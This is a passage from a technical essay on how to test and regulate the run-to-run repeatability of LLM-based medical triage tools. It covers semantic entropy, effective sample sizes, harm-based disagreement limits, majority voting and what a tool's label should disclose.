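The most technical objection is that forcing a tool to give one answer hides useful information. If a model is uncertain whether to recommend emergency care or a visit to the family doctor, repeated runs at a normal temperature will show it. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed would hide that uncertainty without reducing it.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this variation into a score. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy of the groups. If a share $P_i$ of the answers falls in group $i$,

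$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. Across 30 combinations of model and task, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that semantic entropy also performed best overall among the uncertainty scores it tested on clinical questions.

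Variation between runs can separate safer cases from riskier ones. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built an agent that questions a simulated patient, looks up test results and names a diagnosis. They ran it five times on each of 551 hospital cases and scored how similar the five diagnoses were. The agent made three errors in the 272 cases that scored at least 0.90, and 49 errors in the other 279. With three runs per case, seven errors would have scored at least 0.90, and with ten runs, only one would have. However, five runs used about five times as much computation as a single run.

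When Zhang and colleagues withheld the patient's initial history, accuracy fell from 91% to 70% and agreement between runs fell sharply. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words changed much less.

However, agreement between repeated answers does not reveal an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not catch systematic errors, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five wrong answers with the same meaning receive an entropy of zero. Fazla and colleagues induced such errors by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, but the uncertainty scores barely changed. Even on the original questions, the scores were least useful where the models were least accurate.

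Averages can also exaggerate the benefit. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and rejected the questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.3. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3% on the 334 questions that remained. But 294 of those were easier questions, such as which organ the image showed. Only 40 of the 331 questions about abnormalities or diagnoses remained, and GPT-4o answered 18 of those 40 correctly.

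A threshold from one task can also be useless for another. Wienholt and colleagues calculated entropy with base-10 logarithms, so a tool that chooses between only two answers cannot have an entropy above 0.301. Over 15 runs, only an eight-to-seven split would exceed their threshold. A tool that sent the man with the weak hand to the emergency department on nine runs and to his family doctor on six would pass.

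A repeatability requirement should apply to the output that reaches the nurse, and let the manufacturer use variation inside the product. The product can run each case several times in the background and treat any disagreement as a reason for caution, without showing the nurse an answer that changes at random. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes such a system, which sends a case for further review when the entropy of its repeated diagnoses exceeds a threshold.

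### A test for a triage tool

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the tool that advised the man with the weak hand. The table sets out a possible test. Several parts of the test come from published work, but the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the test | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Test the finished product at its live settings and record the version on every run | The FDA's discussion paper, which Lenz describes as evaluating the final user-facing device; the version record is illustrative |
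| Cases | 300 emergencies, 200 non-urgent cases and 100 borderline cases | Representative cases: the RepVig framework; numbers and borderline set: illustrative |
| Equivalent outputs | Clinicians fix a range of acceptable actions for each case in advance | Ranges: Harada; approval by clinicians: illustrative |
| Runs | Two on each of five days, each in a new session | Adapted from laboratory precision studies; numbers illustrative |
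| Measure | Pairwise disagreement, reported beside accuracy | Bellibatlu and colleagues |
| Limits | Stricter for disagreements that could cause more harm | Illustrative |

The test configuration has to match the one nurses will use, except that the tester turns off any answer cache. The tester also lets the seed vary unless the live product uses a fixed seed. It is easy to forget to record the model version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a model name that always pointed to the latest release, and did not record which release answered in its main runs.

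Each case needs its own session because earlier cases can affect later ones. Gürses and Ceylan gave each model all 100 questions in one message, and ChatGPT-5's accuracy dropped from 84% on the first 25 questions to 29% on the last 25. Some of the instability they measured may therefore come from the long message.

Borderline cases should have their own test set because their answers are the most likely to change. In five passes over one set of exam answers, the model tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* changed 2.9% of its verdicts on whether an answer met a marking criterion. For every verdict that changed, the model's average probability for "met" was between 40% and 60%. Clinicians can suggest triage cases that fall between two levels, but a case they find easy may still be borderline for the model. The manufacturer could find such cases by running a larger pool twice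 and adding any whose answers changed. It would have to report results for this set separately, because the set deliberately includes a higher share of unstable cases than a nurse would see.

When clinicians decide which outputs are equivalent, they should compare the action and its timing first. Xiao and colleagues point out that a medically correct explanation can be unsafe if the care it recommends would come too late. Harada found outputs in which the timing was immediate but the action was self-care. For the man with the weak hand, going to the emergency department now and calling an ambulance could both be acceptable, but seeing the family doctor this week could not.

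The ranges also have to be narrow enough to catch real changes. Harada's main range for mild cases included eight of the ten actions, so a tool could switch between recommending rest at home and a clinic visit without counting as inconsistent. That was reasonable in a study of missed emergencies, but a repeatability test would need a stricter range as well. The exact wording can vary freely. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* notes that regulators do not require output to be identical character for character, and the more sensible reading of the EU's repeatability rule does not require it either.

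Running each case twice a day for five days gives ten runs per case, or 6,000 in total. It also lets the manufacturer check whether outputs vary more between days than within a day. If runs on the same day disagree in 3% of pairs but runs on different days disagree in 9%, the service probably changed during the week, and the manufacturer should find out why before it publishes either figure.

### Why cases matter more than runs

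Extra runs are cheap, so a manufacturer may be tempted to test a few cases many times. This makes the results look more certain than they are, because runs on one case tend to resemble each other. If $\rho$ measures that resemblance on a scale from 0 to 1, then $k$ runs on each of $N$ cases carry about as much information about the average patient as

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{Nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

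independent answers. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5. Three thousand runs spread over 300 cases are worth about 545 independent answers. The same number spread over 30 cases is worth only 59, and no number of further runs could raise that above 60.

*Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy by a Leading Language Model* collected 10,000 outputs from GPT-4o on only four emergency cases. That is plenty for studying the effect of temperature on those cases, but for estimating accuracy across emergency patients, the outputs would be equivalent to at most eight independent answers if $\rho$ were 0.5. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by treating their 551 cases as the observations and the five runs on each as repeats.

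Cases can resemble each other too. Harada's 24 urgent cases came from only six scenarios, so the 1,422 urgent outputs amount to six independent tests of how the model handles an emergency. Failing all six is strong evidence of a serious problem, but it is compatible with a true failure rate as low as 61% for such scenarios. Similarly, when Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between tasks of the same type, the range of plausible rates widened to 0% to 100% for two of their four combinations of model and temperature.

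A perfect result also leaves some doubt. If a share $p$ of all emergencies would produce a harmful disagreement in ten runs, the probability of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases with no harmful disagreement | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
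| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

All 300 cases have to be emergencies, because other cases don't test whether the tool misses one. If only 30 of the 300 were emergencies, the row for 30 cases would apply, and the true rate could be almost 10%. The bound also assumes that the cases are a fair sample of real emergencies.

Even ten runs per case will miss rare errors. If the tool gives the dangerous answer on one run in ten for a particular patient, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing it. If it does so on one run in 100, the chance is about 10%. The 1% figure therefore limits only the share of emergencies where ten runs would expose a problem, and the tool may still give the dangerous answer in some others, though less often.

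### Setting limits by harm

The illustrative limits in this table depend on what could happen to the patient, because a single limit would treat a change in advice from self-care to seeing a pharmacist as seriously as a missed stroke.

| What the runs show | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording, same action | Two explanations of why the man needs emergency care | None |
| A change between levels of non-urgent care | Self-care or the family doctor for a mild rash | 10% of pairs |
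| An unnecessary emergency referral on some runs | Self-care or the emergency department for a cold | 2% of pairs |
| A missed emergency on some runs | Emergency care or the family doctor for the weak hand | No cases in 300 |
| A missed emergency on every run | The family doctor every time for the weak hand | No cases in 300 |

The last row covers consistent errors and needs no extra runs, because the clinicians have already decided which actions are acceptable for each case. The manufacturer should still report these errors separately from the row above, because voting between runs may fix an occasional miss but can't fix one that happens every time.

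A tool whose true rate of harmful disagreement is 1% would have only about a 5% chance of passing with no failures in 300 cases, as intended. But a tool with a rate of 0.1% would still fail about one test in four. A regulator could allow one failure, but one failure in 300 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%, so the manufacturer would need about 475 cases to support the same claim.

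Whether 1% is acceptable is a medical and political judgement. In a service that sees 10,000 emergencies a year, chance could decide whether the tool recognised the emergency for up to 100 patients. But the general chatbots that Xiao and colleagues tested would almost certainly fail a 1% limit, since the safest of them recommended too little urgency for 8% of high-risk questions. If the alternative for some patients is no advice, a regulator might reasonably accept a higher rate.

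### Ways to meet the limits

The most dependable approach is to have fixed rules determine the level of care, much as they set insulin doses in UpDoc's product, while the language model talks to the patient and records the symptoms. Clinicians can also read and correct a rule, such as one that sends anyone with new one-sided weakness to the emergency department.

The facts the model records can still vary between runs. If the rules depend on ten facts and the model records each one correctly on 99% of runs, independently of the others, it gets all ten right on about 90% of runs. Rules also handle only the situations their writers thought of, so a manufacturer would lose some of the flexibility that makes an LLM attractive.

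Restricting the output to a short list of actions is easier to add to an existing tool. Harada tested this by making the software enforce a fixed response format. Agreement was often higher than when the format was only requested in the prompt, but every output for the urgent cases still recommended too little urgency. Harada suggests that a fixed format can hide uncertainty by forcing distinct lines of reasoning into a few labels. A list makes disagreements easy to count in testing, but a model that gives two items similar probabilities will still switch between them.

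Majority voting reduces that switching. The product runs the case five times and shows the most common answer. If one run says "admit" with probability $p$, the vote says "admit" with probability

$$q = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

and two separate votes disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. When $p$ is 0.9, $q$ is 0.991, and disagreement falls from 18% to about 1.7%.

| Chance that one run says "admit" | Disagreement between single runs | Disagreement between five-run votes |
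|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting helps least in borderline cases, where it is most needed. It also makes errors more persistent. If the patient should have gone home, a single run would be right 10% of the time and the vote only 0.9% of the time, yet a test that measured only repeatability would show a large improvement.

A stricter version shows an answer only when all five runs agree and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. When $p$ is 0.9, the tool shows "admit" 59% of the time and refers the case 41% of the time. It shows "send home" about once in 100,000 attempts, compared with once in ten for a single run. However, two nurses who entered the same case would see different outputs 48% of the time, so the tool is much less repeatable by a simple count. If the patient needs admission, nearly all of those disagreements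 are between the right answer and a referral. This version would therefore count as an improvement under limits based on harm, but would fail a single limit on disagreement.

These calculations assume that the five runs are independent. With a fixed seed, all five may give the same answer, and voting would then give the same result as a single run.

### When to test again

A repeatability result applies only to the configuration that was tested. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, which used ChatGPT in 2023, repeated queries gave similar suggestions each time. When the researchers entered the same example case in May 2024, newer versions sometimes recommended a heart stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

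The manufacturer should therefore run the full test after any change to the model or to the rules that choose the level of care. After smaller changes, such as a new server, a revised prompt or an addition to the document library, it could rerun a fixed subset of perhaps 60 cases and repeat the full test if the answers shift. This division is an example, and a manufacturer could write it into a change control plan, which the FDA already allows.

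Some changes come without notice, so the subset also needs to be run on a schedule. Gürses and Ceylan recommend periodic re-evaluation as models evolve. Lenz notes that current US quality rules call for new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but that a generative tool may drift without such a change. Running the subset monthly would be a reasonable start, with an extra run after any report of contradictory advice.

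A repeatability test has to compare runs case by case. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, average scores were similar across three runs, but between 3% and 5% of the individual classifications differed from one run to another.

### What the label should disclose

Harada recommends that audits of triage tools report the safety of the main action separately from other signs of urgency, and also state the sampling settings and whether the software enforced a response format. Bellibatlu and colleagues want pairwise disagreement reported beside accuracy. A label for nurses could put these together in a few lines. For an invented tool it might read:

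> Version 4.2 was tested on 600 written cases, ten times each over five days. In the 300 emergency cases, no run recommended less than emergency care, but the true rate of cases in which a run would do so could be as high as 1%. Advice differed in 6% of pairs of runs for non-urgent cases and 24% for borderline cases. Each answer is the majority of five runs. The system was last retested on 1 November, after a model update.

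The line about voting matters because the nurse needs to know that asking again is a weak check. A tool that votes, or that fixes its seed, will usually repeat its answer even when the model was close to giving different advice. If the product detects disagreement between its background runs, it should show that beside the answer, because the nurse can't tell from a general rate for borderline cases whether this patient is one of them.

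Hospitals and researchers need more detail than nurses do. The manufacturer should publish the source of the cases, the ranges of acceptable actions and how many times each answer appeared for each case. With those counts, a hospital could set its own stricter limits or check whether the unstable cases resemble the patients it sees most often.
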